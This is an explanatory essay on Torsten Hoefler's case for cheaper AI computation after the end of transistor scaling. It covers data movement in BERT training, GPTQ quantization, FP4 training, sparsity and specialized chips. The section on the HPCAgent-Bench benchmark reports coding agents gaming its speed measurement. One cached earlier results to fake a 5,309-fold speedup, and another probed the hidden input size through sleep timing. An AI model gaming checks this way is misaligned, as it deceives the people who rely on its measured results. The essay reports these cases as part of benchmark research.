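# Torsten Hoefler on performance engineering after Moore's law and specialized AI hardware

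## Hoefler's argument and the hardware limits behind it

Torsten Hoefler is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on high-performance computing (HPC), the design and programming of supercomputers. He directs the university's Scalable Parallel Computing Laboratory and is Chief Architect for AI and Machine Learning at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), home of the Alps supercomputer. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery awarded him the ACM Prize in Computing for contributions to HPC and to "the ongoing AI revolution" (ACM, 2025). In talks and interviews he argues that AI needs much cheaper computation, which he expects to come from moving less data, building more specialized hardware, and designing models, chips and networks together.

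Hoefler's laboratory has the motto "Performance as a Science". In a 2024 interview with ACM, he said the group builds mathematical models of what a program needs, what a machine can supply, and how well the two fit. AI now builds on some of his older work. He helped develop the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard way for a supercomputer's processors to exchange data, and he describes the communication libraries that AI systems use as "essentially mini-MPI libraries".

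Hoefler also works with companies that would gain if the industry took his advice. He is a long-term consultant to Microsoft on large-scale AI and networking. He credits engineers at Microsoft Azure, its cloud business, as contributors in the slides of two 2025 talks, *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models* in June and *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* in September. He is scientific advisor to the chip company Axelera AI, whose chief technology officer questioned him for Eleftheriou's *Interview with Torsten Hoefler, Axelera AI’s Scientific Advisor*. He told ACM that he co-chairs the transport working group of Ultra Ethernet, an industry effort to set a networking standard for AI. These ties are a reason to give his measurements more weight than his estimates, though they don't make him wrong.

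### Why smaller transistors stopped being enough

Chips compute with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a 2020 summary from *Science*, Charles Leiserson and colleagues trace the rule to a 1975 prediction by Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, and write that it held "until recently" (reproduced in Shalf, 2025, *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*).

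Dennard scaling is the companion rule that power per area stays constant as transistors shrink. A switching transistor draws power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage with it, by a factor of k, then capacitance falls by a factor of k, the square of the voltage falls by k², and the frequency can rise by k. Each transistor then draws 1/k² as much power, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so the power per area is unchanged. While the rule held, each generation of chips delivered more and faster switches for the same electricity and heat. It broke down when engineers could no longer lower the voltage without the transistors leaking too much current.

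In Stanford slides from 2026, John Hennessy dates the end of both rules to around 2012 and connects it to the flat performance of general-purpose processors since then. The computer architect Christos Kozyrakis was more cautious about Moore's law, saying in an interview with the IEEE Computer Society that it had slowed and that chips were increasingly short of power. In *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023), Matsuoka, Domke, Hoefler and colleagues expect the cost of a transistor to flatten or even rise because the most advanced factories are so expensive.

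Dennard scaling never applied to wires. Shalf, who heads the computer science department at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives a rule of thumb that the power a copper wire uses grows with the signal's frequency and the wire's length, and falls as its cross-section grows. If every dimension of a wire is halved, its cross-section drops to a quarter, so by this rule it uses twice the power at the same frequency. Much of a chip's data also has to travel distances that do not shrink with the transistors, such as the distance to a separate memory chip. Shalf concludes that moving data over wires is starting to use more energy than computing with it. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap by university researchers and engineers from Nvidia, Google, AMD and other companies, states that it already does.

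### What AI chips spend their time on

An accelerator is a chip that does certain computations faster than a general-purpose processor. The best-known examples in AI are the graphics processor (GPU) and Google's TPU. Designers of accelerators specialize them, giving up generality to do one class of computation faster or with less energy. For neural networks, that class is matrix multiplication, also called GEMM, which multiplies the rows of one table of numbers with the columns of another and adds up the products. In an interview with Lim, in *Defining the Future of AI*, Hoefler gave as his example the tensor core, a circuit inside a GPU that only multiplies matrices.

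Whether such a circuit helps depends on how often the chip can reuse a number after fetching it. Hoefler cites matrices of 12,288 by 12,288 numbers for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At four bytes per number, each matrix takes up about 600 megabytes. Multiplying two of them takes some 1.9 trillion multiply-and-add steps. If the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once, it moves about 1.8 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per 1,000 steps. Adding the same two matrices moves the same amount of data for only 151 million additions, or 12 bytes per addition. The addition is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

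Matrix multiplication can become memory-bound too. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Hoefler notes that the matrices for this work are "tall & skinny". In the extreme case, the chip multiplies a large matrix by a single column, so it uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication. Serving many users at once increases the number of multiplications per fetched weight, because the chip can use the same weight for all of them.

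Co-design means shaping the algorithm, the software, the chip and the network together instead of one after another. Hoefler described it to Lim as tailoring HPC hardware to the workload, the algorithm and the data. His examples included number formats with few bits and neural networks in which most connections are missing. Each speeds up computation only if the chip can use it.

### The argument, and who states which part

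Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. Smaller transistors no longer make computation cheap by themselves.
2. Moving numbers costs more time and energy than computing with them.
3. Neural networks consist almost wholly of one operation, and they tolerate rough numbers and missing connections.
4. AI will need far more computation than it uses now.
5. So cheaper AI computation has to come from moving less data, from specialized hardware and from co-design.

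Hoefler has stated the second premise repeatedly. At a panel of the SC21 supercomputing conference, he said that data movement "dominates everything else" and that ranking computers by their arithmetic speed misses the point (Russell, 2022, *SC21 Panel on Programming Models*). He complained to Eleftheriou that computer scientists teach students to count operations when they should also count transfers. The 2025 slides include the line "Moving Data is Most Expensive!". Dongarra, Reed and Gannon independently name energy and data movement, ahead of peak arithmetic speed, as the dominant constraints on scientific computing.

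The first premise is harder to find in Hoefler's own statements. He doesn't mention Moore's law in either of the 2025 slide decks. At SC21, another panelist, Maya Gokhale of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, blamed scaling laws for the turn to specialized hardware. The clearest statement he co-wrote dates from January 2023, when Matsuoka, Hoefler and colleagues wrote that computing was going through "massive change" because Moore's law, Dennard scaling and other such rules were ending. Otherwise the premise comes from people like Shalf, Hennessy and Nvidia's Mike O'Connor. In *Supercomputing after Device Scaling Stops*, O'Connor (2025) told a conference that Moore's law and Dennard scaling no longer offer an easy path to better supercomputers.

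The words "has to" in the conclusion are justified only because transistors are no longer getting cheaper and cooler on the old schedule. If they were, the industry could wait for better ones. The case for moving less data would still hold, because shrinking transistors does not improve wires, and better transistors would only widen the gap between arithmetic and data movement.

Hoefler's co-authors are most cautious about specialization. Matsuoka and colleagues reject the idea that supercomputers will resemble smartphones, with a separate circuit for every task. One of their reasons is Amdahl's law. If special hardware speeds up a fraction p of a program's running time by a factor s, the whole program runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If p is 0.9, even infinitely fast hardware makes the program at most 10 times as fast. They add that idle circuits waste a lot of money, because processors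 account for over half the purchase price of a supercomputer. They also expect few scientists to learn an arcane way of programming for a machine with a tiny market.

They make an exception for hardware that serves "some major proportion of the workload", and AI hardware seems to qualify. By Hoefler's count, matrix multiplication makes up more than 95% of the arithmetic in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. But p in Amdahl's law is a share of running time, not arithmetic, and he told the SC21 panel that the two differ widely. Hennessy thinks the first decade of specialized chips is nearly over, the easy gains are "largely harvested", and the field needs new algorithms.

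### Three eras and the shift to inference

The fourth premise rests on Hoefler's short history of language models, titled "The Age of Computation", which he divides into three eras. In the era of model size scaling, from the transformer in 2017 through GPT-3 to ChatGPT in 2022, developers improved models by adding parameters, the numbers (mostly weights) that a model learns. These larger models were expensive to serve to millions of customers. So in the era of data scaling, which he begins with Meta's Llama in 2023, developers trained smaller models on more and better text. This took more training computation but made each answer cheaper. The era of reasoning scaling began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

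Reasoning is costly because one answer takes many runs of the model. In the design Hoefler sketches, one language model proposes several possible next steps, a second rates them, and a search program follows the promising ones. This can take thousands of model runs per reasoning step. He lists OpenAI's December 2024 prices as $10 per million tokens for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, and $60 for o1, a reasoning model. For o3, the successor to o1, he lists more than $5,000 for a single task.

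From this he infers that growth in demand is shifting from pre-training, the first and longest phase of training on huge amounts of text, to inference, the running of a finished model. A shortage of training data would also favor this shift, and in a March 2025 interview for CSCS he told Russo (2025) that developers "will soon run out of data" to train language models. He emphasized inference before reasoning models appeared. In the abstract of his August 2023 keynote, *Scalable and Efficient AI*, Hoefler (2023) called training "only a small fraction" of practical AI computation and inference the harder problem.

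Developments since then have mostly supported his argument. Converge Digest reports a keynote in which Nvidia's Ian Buck presented new hardware and systems built around inference, and said that software alone had doubled the output of the company's Blackwell chips since their launch. In June 2026, Duraisamy's *Ode to relentless engineering* included the power draw of a million "agent-hours" (hours of work by models that carry out long tasks by themselves) among the open questions about AI's energy use. Neither source shows that training has shrunk, but Hoefler's argument does not depend on that. Chen and colleagues set their efficiency targets for both training and inference.

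At a conference in Osaka in January 2026, Hoefler disputed the saying that data is the new oil and called computation the defining resource of AI today, according to Swissnex's *AI at Scale*. He had made the same case in a late 2024 insideHPC podcast, *Torsten Hoefler on the Present and Future of HPC-AI*. This is consistent with his views on data movement, because "data" has two meanings here. He thinks training text matters less than it did, while moving numbers between memory and arithmetic units makes computation resource-intensive.

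### The claim of a 1,000-fold improvement

In both 2025 talks, Hoefler promises to show "how to improve cost by 1,000x" and sums up with a more than 1,000-fold improvement in cost and performance. According to the slides, quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, brings a factor of 10, and adding sparsity, which leaves out weights that are zero, raises the total from model compression to a factor of 100. The slides also list bandwidth as 10 to 15 times cheaper with HammingMesh, a network layout from his group. He does not show the calculation, but multiplying 100 by 10 to 15 gives 1,000 to 1,500.

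He has been less consistent about whether this has happened yet. The abstract of the September talk, *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (2025), credits existing optimizations with "a staggering 1,000x cost reduction". He told Russo that his work with colleagues had sped up AI training by a factor of 10 to 1,000, a wide range whose lower end is a good but ordinary result. Chen and colleagues also name a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, but as a goal for the next ten years. Both 1,000-fold figures can be right if they are measured from different starting points. Hoefler's slides start from dense networks with 32-bit numbers, and the roadmap starts from the systems of 2026.

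Market prices offer a rough check. Duraisamy, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of equivalent output fell from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about 7 cents in late 2024, a factor of nearly 300. This drop makes a very large total believable, but it is weak evidence for Hoefler's particular list, since smaller and better-trained models, newer chips and competition between sellers also push prices down.

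Hoefler's three figures cannot simply be multiplied. Factors multiply only if they reduce the same cost and if applying one leaves the others intact, but his measure different things: the 10 is a reduction in data, the 100 a gain in processing efficiency, and the 10 to 15 a discount on network bandwidth. Suppose the network accounts for 20% of a computation's cost and processing for the other 80%. Making processing 100 times cheaper and the network 10 times cheaper reduces the cost to 0.8/100 + 0.2/10 = 0.028 of the original, an improvement of about 36-fold. If compression also cuts network traffic 100-fold, the network's cost falls 1,000-fold and the total becomes 0.8/100 + 0.2/1,000 = 0.0082, an improvement of about 122-fold. The total would improve 1,000-fold only if the network accounted for the entire cost.

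The 20% is a made-up figure, and the real share differs between workloads. Hoefler's group has since published evidence of this in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026), with Hoefler as the last author. The group modeled training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs and found that sensitivity to the network varied substantially between workloads. More bandwidth helped some workloads and had little effect on others.

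## Data movement inside the chip: the transformer training study

The main measured evidence for Hoefler's claim about data movement comes from one network on one type of GPU. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) examined what takes up the time when a GPU trains BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018. Hoefler is the last author, and the paper appeared at the MLSys conference in 2021. The group used Nvidia V100 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, on the Lassen supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. BERT is a stack of identical layers, so they studied a single layer, which processed 8 texts of 512 tokens at a time and stored each number in 16 bits.

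### Where the time goes

The group first represented the computation as a dataflow graph using DaCe (short for "data-centric"), a programming system from Hoefler's laboratory that generates such graphs from Python code. The nodes are stored arrays and computations, and the edges are the data that move between them. A programmer can then change how data move without changing what the program computes. The graph covered both halves of a training step: the forward pass, which computes the layer's output, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight.

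The group used the graph to count the operations and data traffic of each operator, which is a single step such as a multiplication. They sorted the operators into three classes: matrix multiplications; statistical normalizations, which add up or compare the numbers in a row and then rescale them; and element-wise operators, which treat each number separately. They then timed each class in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks.

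| Operator class | Share of runtime | Share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 61.0% | 99.80% |
| Statistical normalization | 25.5% | 0.17% |
| Element-wise | 13.5% | 0.03% |

So 0.2% of the arithmetic takes 39% of the time, because these operators do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch. For example, one matrix multiplication in the layer performed 25.8 billion operations in 333 microseconds, while a softmax, which turns a row of scores into weights that add up to 1, performed fewer than a billion in 453 microseconds.

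Faster matrix units would speed up only 61% of the layer's runtime, so Amdahl's law limits the gain. Doubling their speed would make the layer 1 / (0.39 + 0.61/2) = 1.44 times as fast, and infinitely fast units would make it 1/0.39, or about 2.6 times as fast. The same law limits Hoefler's remedy, since the layer would run 1/0.61, or about 1.6 times as fast, if all the other operators took no time.

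The other operators are memory-bound, so they gain nothing from faster arithmetic. *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025) derives this for a GPU that fetches data and computes at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the runtime.

Hoefler cited these figures at the SC21 panel as evidence against the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. According to Russell, he said they arose because engineers had heavily optimized matrix multiplication over the years. The figures support his case against counting operations, since anyone who did only that would have ignored the 0.2%. They are weaker support for his remark that data movement dominates everything else, because matrix multiplication still took most of the time. But it ran at only 43% of the GPU's peak speed, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute this partly to how fast the chip can feed numbers to its tensor cores,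 which is also a matter of data movement. Hoefler also cited the figures while talking about models like GPT-3, but the group had timed a layer of the much smaller BERT.

### Fusion, data layout and search

GPU software normally runs each operator as a separate kernel, a small program that reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its result back. Operator fusion merges neighboring operators into one kernel so that the intermediate results stay on the chip. At one point, BERT runs three operators in a row that add a constant to each of 16.8 million numbers, set the negative values to zero, and randomly drop some of the rest to make training more robust. PyTorch's three kernels took 348 microseconds in total, and the group's fused kernel took 183.

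The group fused operators wherever they loop over their data in compatible ways, but left the matrix multiplications almost untouched. They tested a code library that can fuse other operators into a matrix multiplication, but it was about 40 microseconds slower than Nvidia's standard library, and fusion saved less time than that.

The group next chose the data layout, the order in which an array's numbers sit in memory. GPUs read neighboring numbers together, so a kernel runs faster if the numbers it needs next are stored side by side. The group timed every feasible layout for every operator because rules of thumb proved unreliable. For one fused kernel, the best layout took 65 microseconds, while the worst layout that followed those rules took 771. Better layouts also sped up matrix multiplications by up to 52%.

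The best layout for one operator can slow down the next, so the group had to choose kernels together rather than pick the fastest one each time. They built a second graph, in which each node is a possible layout of the data between two operators. Each edge carries the time of the fastest kernel that takes one layout as input and produces the other. The shortest path through this graph gives the fastest combination, and a standard algorithm finds it in seconds. Some operators on this path run slower than in PyTorch because their output layout saves more time later. The result came within 6% of a hypothetical version in which every operator uses its fastest layout.

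### How large the gains were

Fusion reduced data movement by up to 22.91%. In the slides of his June 2025 talk, Hoefler reports a resulting speedup of 30% over PyTorch, 20% over TensorFlow with XLA (Google's framework with its optimizing compiler) and 8% over DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that engineers had tuned by hand for BERT on the same GPU. These speedups are consistent with the layer times on the slides, where the forward and backward passes together take 7.01 milliseconds in the group's version, 9.14 in PyTorch, 8.40 in TensorFlow and 7.60 in DeepSpeed.

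These gains are for one layer, although the slides present them as gains for BERT-large. On 128 GPUs, the group's version of the whole model trained 1.19 times as fast as Nvidia's PyTorch version. Nvidia's version already had some fused kernels, and the group had not optimized the parts of the model outside the layers.

The slides also list an estimated saving of $3.6 million for GPT-3, which is 30% of that model's reported training cost of $12 million. This is too high even on the group's own numbers, because a program that runs 1.30 times as fast takes 23% less time, not 30%. The saving would be about $2.8 million, or $1.9 million with the 1.19 times speedup measured for a whole model. All of these estimates are extrapolated from BERT.

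A good part of the gain came from matrix multiplication. According to the paper's kernel timings, better layouts and algorithms made it 540 microseconds faster, and the other operators became 833 microseconds faster. The other operators still took 35% of the time after optimization.

### Whether the 39% still holds

The share of time spent on matrix multiplication depends on how fast the hardware does it. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) reports that BERT-large, running inference with 32-bit numbers on each of two Intel server processors, spends 87 to 89% of its time on matrix multiplications and the small steps attached to them. The share falls when the newer processor switches to 16-bit numbers.

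Since the V100, the arithmetic speed of GPUs has continued to grow faster than their memory bandwidth. According to specifications listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 16-bit arithmetic became 7.2 times as fast from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, while memory bandwidth became only 4 times as large. But the gap stopped widening after the H100, at least for 16-bit numbers. The A100 can perform 156 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, its successor the H100 can perform 295, and the later B200 can perform 281.

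Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the best recent figures for large models. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the execution time in Llama-3 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), and less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast matrix units would speed up the dense model by at most 3.3 times and DeepSeek-V3 by less than 2 times. The comparison with BERT is rough, because Ivanov and colleagues counted the multiplications inside attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other) as matrix multiplication, while current software often runs attention as one fused kernel, which a profiler may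 list separately from matrix multiplication.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes a team's further training of DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, reports an even lower share for matrix-like operators, 33.3% of kernel time. The team made this profile to find out what to optimize, so it shows an early state of their software.

The 39% therefore depends on the model. It is closer to 30% for a large dense model and more than half for mixture-of-experts models, which makes Hoefler's case against counting operations stronger today than it was for BERT. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) supports him, reporting that dividing a model's operations by the chip's peak speed overestimates how fast the model trains, and that treating the experts' many small multiplications as one large one can overstate the chip's efficiency up to tenfold.

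But data movement explains less of the lost time than it did for BERT. Nvidia describes two other causes in DeepSeek-V3. Each expert receives only about 128 tokens at a time, while tensor cores need thousands to reach full speed. The model also runs so many small kernels that the CPU can't launch them fast enough to keep the GPU busy. Recording a sequence of kernels and replaying it with a single command made training 10% faster. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), a fused normalization kernel was 6.9 times as fast as the standard one but did not speed up inference in OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model. Each forward pass needed about a thousand kernel launches, and faster normalization does not reduce the time they take.

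Engineers can now fuse more operators to reduce data movement than Hoefler's group could. *CODA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the BERT study and finds that operators outside matrix multiplication still take up a "nontrivial fraction" of training time for a billion-parameter model on an H100. CODA fuses other operators into the matrix multiplication, an approach that was not worthwhile in 2020. A GPU computes a large product in small blocks called tiles, and CODA applies the next operators to each tile before it leaves the chip.

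Normalization is difficult because it divides each row by a number that depends on the whole row, and a row is wider than a tile. Guo and colleagues have the GPU multiply by the next weight matrix first and scale afterwards. This gives the same result because (r × h)W = r × (hW), where h is a row, r its scaling factor and W the next weight matrix. A small extra kernel adds up the tiles' contributions to r. So far, CODA works on single GPUs and for standard transformers.

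### AI agents as performance engineers

In 2020, this kind of tuning took a research group, but coding agents have since done some of it. For one version of CODA, Guo and colleagues had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write most of the kernels from a specification and worked examples, with light human supervision. In *AgenticCANN* (2026), agents wrote normalization kernels for Huawei's chips that ran 6.2 to 6.65 times as fast as the originals. The language model that used them became only 8.3 to 10.1% faster, about what Amdahl's law predicts, because normalization had taken 11% of its running time.

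Hoefler's group now studies such agents too. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), again with Hoefler as the last author, is a benchmark of 722 pieces of performance-critical code. These are short loops that are hard to run in parallel, code from scientific programs such as weather and climate models, and whole neural networks or parts of them. Each task comes with a simple reference version in Python, and the agent has to return a faster program for a CPU or GPU. A separate judge program checks the returned program on hidden inputs and times it. A difference in speed counts only if it is statistically significant.

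The agents' programs were up to 3.0 times as fast as those of Pluto and up to 5.0 times as fast as those of PPCG, two compilers that parallelize code automatically. (In the first version of the paper, from October 14, Budanaz and colleagues reported 689 tasks and a top speedup of 4.2.) The agents worked on an AMD chip, and the gains mostly carried over to an Nvidia one. Some programs were written for one specific device, including 29% of those in C. Of the rest, 93 to 99% remained correct.

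Measurement mattered for the agents, as it had for the BERT group. Agents that could not check their code's speed as they worked produced code about 12% slower, though they used fewer tokens. Some agents tried to exploit the measurement. When the group relaxed the rules and kept the inputs fixed, one answer scored a 5,309-fold speedup by storing its earlier result, but its speedup on fresh inputs was 20-fold. Another agent tried to learn the hidden input size by submitting code whose sleep time depended on it. The judge flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for manual inspection.

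The benchmark has so far tested only three models, all open-weight, so it gives little evidence of what the strongest agents can do. Results also vary a lot by chance. On one task, 20 identical runs of the same model gave speedups between 0.51 and 100. Compilers like Pluto and PPCG are also easier to beat than software tuned by experts. When the agents had to spread neural networks over 16 GPUs, 8 of 11 answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B were faster than PyTorch's distributed version. The other two models reached only 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed.

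## Specialized arithmetic: fewer bits, fewer weights and AI chips

A chip can move and multiply numbers faster if they have fewer bits. A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size, and mantissa bits that set its precision. FP4, the smallest format on Nvidia's current chips, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. The peak rate of Nvidia's B200 GPU doubles with each halving of the bits, from 2,250 trillion operations per second in FP16 to 4,500 trillion in FP8 and 9,000 trillion in FP4, according to *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026).

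### How few bits a weight needs

Hoefler argues for small formats by pointing to the brain. In his June 2025 slides, he asks why AI computes in FP32 when neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, can "reliably distinguish 24 strengths" of connection. That is about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24) per connection, or synapse. This is weak evidence because brains and transformers learn differently, and an engineer can't infer from a synapse's precision how rounding a transformer's weights would affect its answers. Hoefler acknowledges in the slides that rounding to fewer than 5 bits "is not so simple".

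Experiments give better evidence. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, with Hoefler among the four authors, showed how to round the weights of a finished model to 3 or 4 bits without retraining it. Rounding every weight to the nearest permitted value works poorly at 3 bits, so GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights after each rounding. It treats one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run 128 passages of ordinary web text through the model and record the matrix's inputs, X.
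2. Compute H = 2XXᵀ. This is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the output error ‖WX − ŴX‖², where Ŵ is the rounded matrix. It describes how much an error in each weight matters and which other weights can compensate for it.
3. Round one column of W.
4. In each row, divide the rounding error by the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹, multiply the result by the matching row of H⁻¹, and subtract it from the weights that are not yet rounded.
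5. Repeat with the next column until none is left.

For example, if two inputs always rise and fall together, GPTQ can round one weight down and raise the other by about the same amount, and the output hardly changes.

An older method did this separately for each row, always picking the weight that would add the least error, and took far too long for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters, so all rows can share one order and one H⁻¹. They also finish 128 columns at a time before updating the rest of the matrix. This made the program about 10 times as fast on very large models because it accesses memory less often, though it does the same amount of arithmetic. One A100 GPU rounded OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours.

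Frantar and colleagues measured the loss of quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OPT-175B scored 8.34 with 16-bit weights, and GPTQ raised this to 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits. Plain rounding gave 10.54 at 4 bits and about 7,300 at 3 bits, which makes the model useless. Small models got worse by more, and the perplexity of a version with 125 million parameters rose from 27.65 to 53.85 with GPTQ at 3 bits. GPTQ remains a standard point of comparison, and *G²PTQ* (2026) tests a newer method against it.

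The 3-bit OPT-175B generated text 3.25 times as fast on one A100 as the 16-bit version did on five, using about one-sixteenth of the GPU time per token. The GPU converts each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the whole gain comes from moving less data. The test served one request at a time. The speedup would be smaller on a GPU serving many users at once, because it reuses each weight it fetches across requests.

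In his slides, Hoefler puts the reduction in data from 3-bit weights at "10x". This is right compared with 32-bit weights (32/3 is 10.7), but large models already used 16 bits, for which the factor is 5.3, in line with the "more than 5×" that Frantar and colleagues report. For 8-bit weights it is only 2.7. Hoefler also mixes up two models. He discusses Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and then writes that 3 bits bring the size to 66 GiB, which fits on one A100. At 3 bits, PaLM would take about 200 GB and need three A100s. The 66 GiB figure matches a model with about 175 billion parameters, and Frantar and colleagues give 63 GB for OPT-175B.

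### Training in 8 and 4 bits

GPTQ works on models that have already been trained, so it does not reduce the computation needed for training. Using fewer bits per number is also harder during training, because training adds up a huge number of small corrections, and rounding errors that mostly go in one direction accumulate.

FP8 training is now common, and Nvidia has tested FP4. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in NVFP4, its own version of FP4. In NVFP4, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits. Nvidia randomly rounded the gradients, which are used to correct the model's weights, up or down. A value of 2.3, for example, becomes 3 with a probability of 30% and otherwise 2, so the errors cancel out on average. Nvidia also mixed neighboring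 numbers in some multiplications to spread out extreme values that would not fit the format.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The FP4 model was a few points worse at coding. Its loss, the prediction error that training minimizes, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

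Nvidia's "4-bit training" also used higher-precision formats. It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, a 16-bit format, and the master copy of the weights in FP32. When Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found the same with a better recipe. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, their models of 8 and 30 billion parameters finished a trillion tokens with losses less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those of BF16 training, respectively. With all layers in FP4, the smaller model diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments cannot show which one is best. Seven of the paper's ten authors work at Nvidia, so it does not independently confirm Nvidia's result.

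Neither study reports how much time or money FP4 saved. Nvidia gives only the chips' arithmetic rates, which are two to three times as high in FP4 as in FP8. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of training time, as in Nvidia's profile of Llama-3 405B, then by Amdahl's law these rates would make training at most 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. The layers left in higher precision reduce the gain further.

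### Leaving out weights

Hoefler's case for sparsity also begins with the brain, which is "not densely connected". According to his slides, BERT and GPT models with 95% of their weights removed have "essentially same quality" and are "up to 20x cheaper". He cites *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey he wrote with four colleagues, which reports that sparse networks generalize as well as dense ones, if not better. The survey predates ChatGPT and Llama, so it cannot show that current language models would keep their quality after losing that many weights.

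The 20 is 1/0.05, the factor by which the number of weights falls. It leaves out the storage needed to record where each remaining weight belongs. If one weight in 20 remains, the storage works out as follows.

| Storage of 20 weights | Bits | Saving over 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, at 32 bits each | 640 | 1× |
| All 20, at 4 bits each | 80 | 8× |
| One 4-bit weight with a 16-bit index | 20 | 32× |
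| One 4-bit weight with a 5-bit offset | 9 | 71× |

With a 16-bit index, removing 95% of the weights makes a 4-bit model only 4 times smaller, because the index takes up four times as many bits as the weight. An offset is shorter because it records only the number of zeros since the last remaining weight. But a five-bit offset can only represent gaps of up to 31 zeros, and if the remaining weights are scattered at random, about a fifth of the gaps are longer. Each long gap needs a dummy entry, which lowers the compression from 71-fold to about 57-fold. Both figures are below the 100-fold that Hoefler's slides give for compression as a whole.

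Saving arithmetic is harder. Tensor cores multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros almost never fill a whole block. With 95% of weights set to zero at random, only about two in a million 16-by-16 blocks would be all zeros. Nvidia's GPUs since the A100 can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, two in every four neighboring weights, but this at most doubles the arithmetic rate.

Current accelerators do better with coarser sparsity. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software skips whole experts, and the ones it uses are ordinary dense matrices. The larger model that Agrusa and colleagues trained uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic about 10-fold, but all 30 billion must still be held in memory.

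### Whether specialized chips pay

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, makes the best case for specialization in these sources. It separates the benefits of better transistors from those of better design by estimating what chips made with 12-nanometer technology, an older manufacturing generation, would gain from a move to 3 nanometers. Arithmetic on the same chip area would become 14.5 times as fast, but memory bandwidth would not change. A transformer that spends 64% of its time limited by arithmetic, 26% by bandwidth and 10% by delays would run at most 2.9 times as fast, while engineers would traditionally have expected a factor of 8.

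The second part of the study compares a 12-nanometer design called Galileo with Nvidia's GPUs. Galileo omits FP64 and the GPU's large register files, and its memory sends data to the arithmetic units without waiting for requests. A version with about the same peak arithmetic throughput as the 7-nanometer A100 was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training, with 6 to 7 times the power efficiency. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometer H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, but it was slower on BERT training, where the H100 benefited from FP8.

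The study simulated Galileo rather than building it, and compared the simulated figures with results from real GPUs. The larger version of Galileo has only 32 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. The tests cover only single machines and include only one transformer language model, BERT. The article also describes software as a major hurdle for new designs. The comparison supports specialization for neural networks in general, but Galileo's narrow lead over the H100 could easily disappear in a real product.

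Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, argues that specialization becomes harder to justify as AI grows. Lu gives a share x of a chip to specialized units and the rest to programmable ones. The specialized units are R times as efficient, but they can do only the bounded part of the work, where more computation would not improve the result. The scalable share S, where more computation keeps improving the result, stays on the programmable units. The running time is then

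T(x) = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x).

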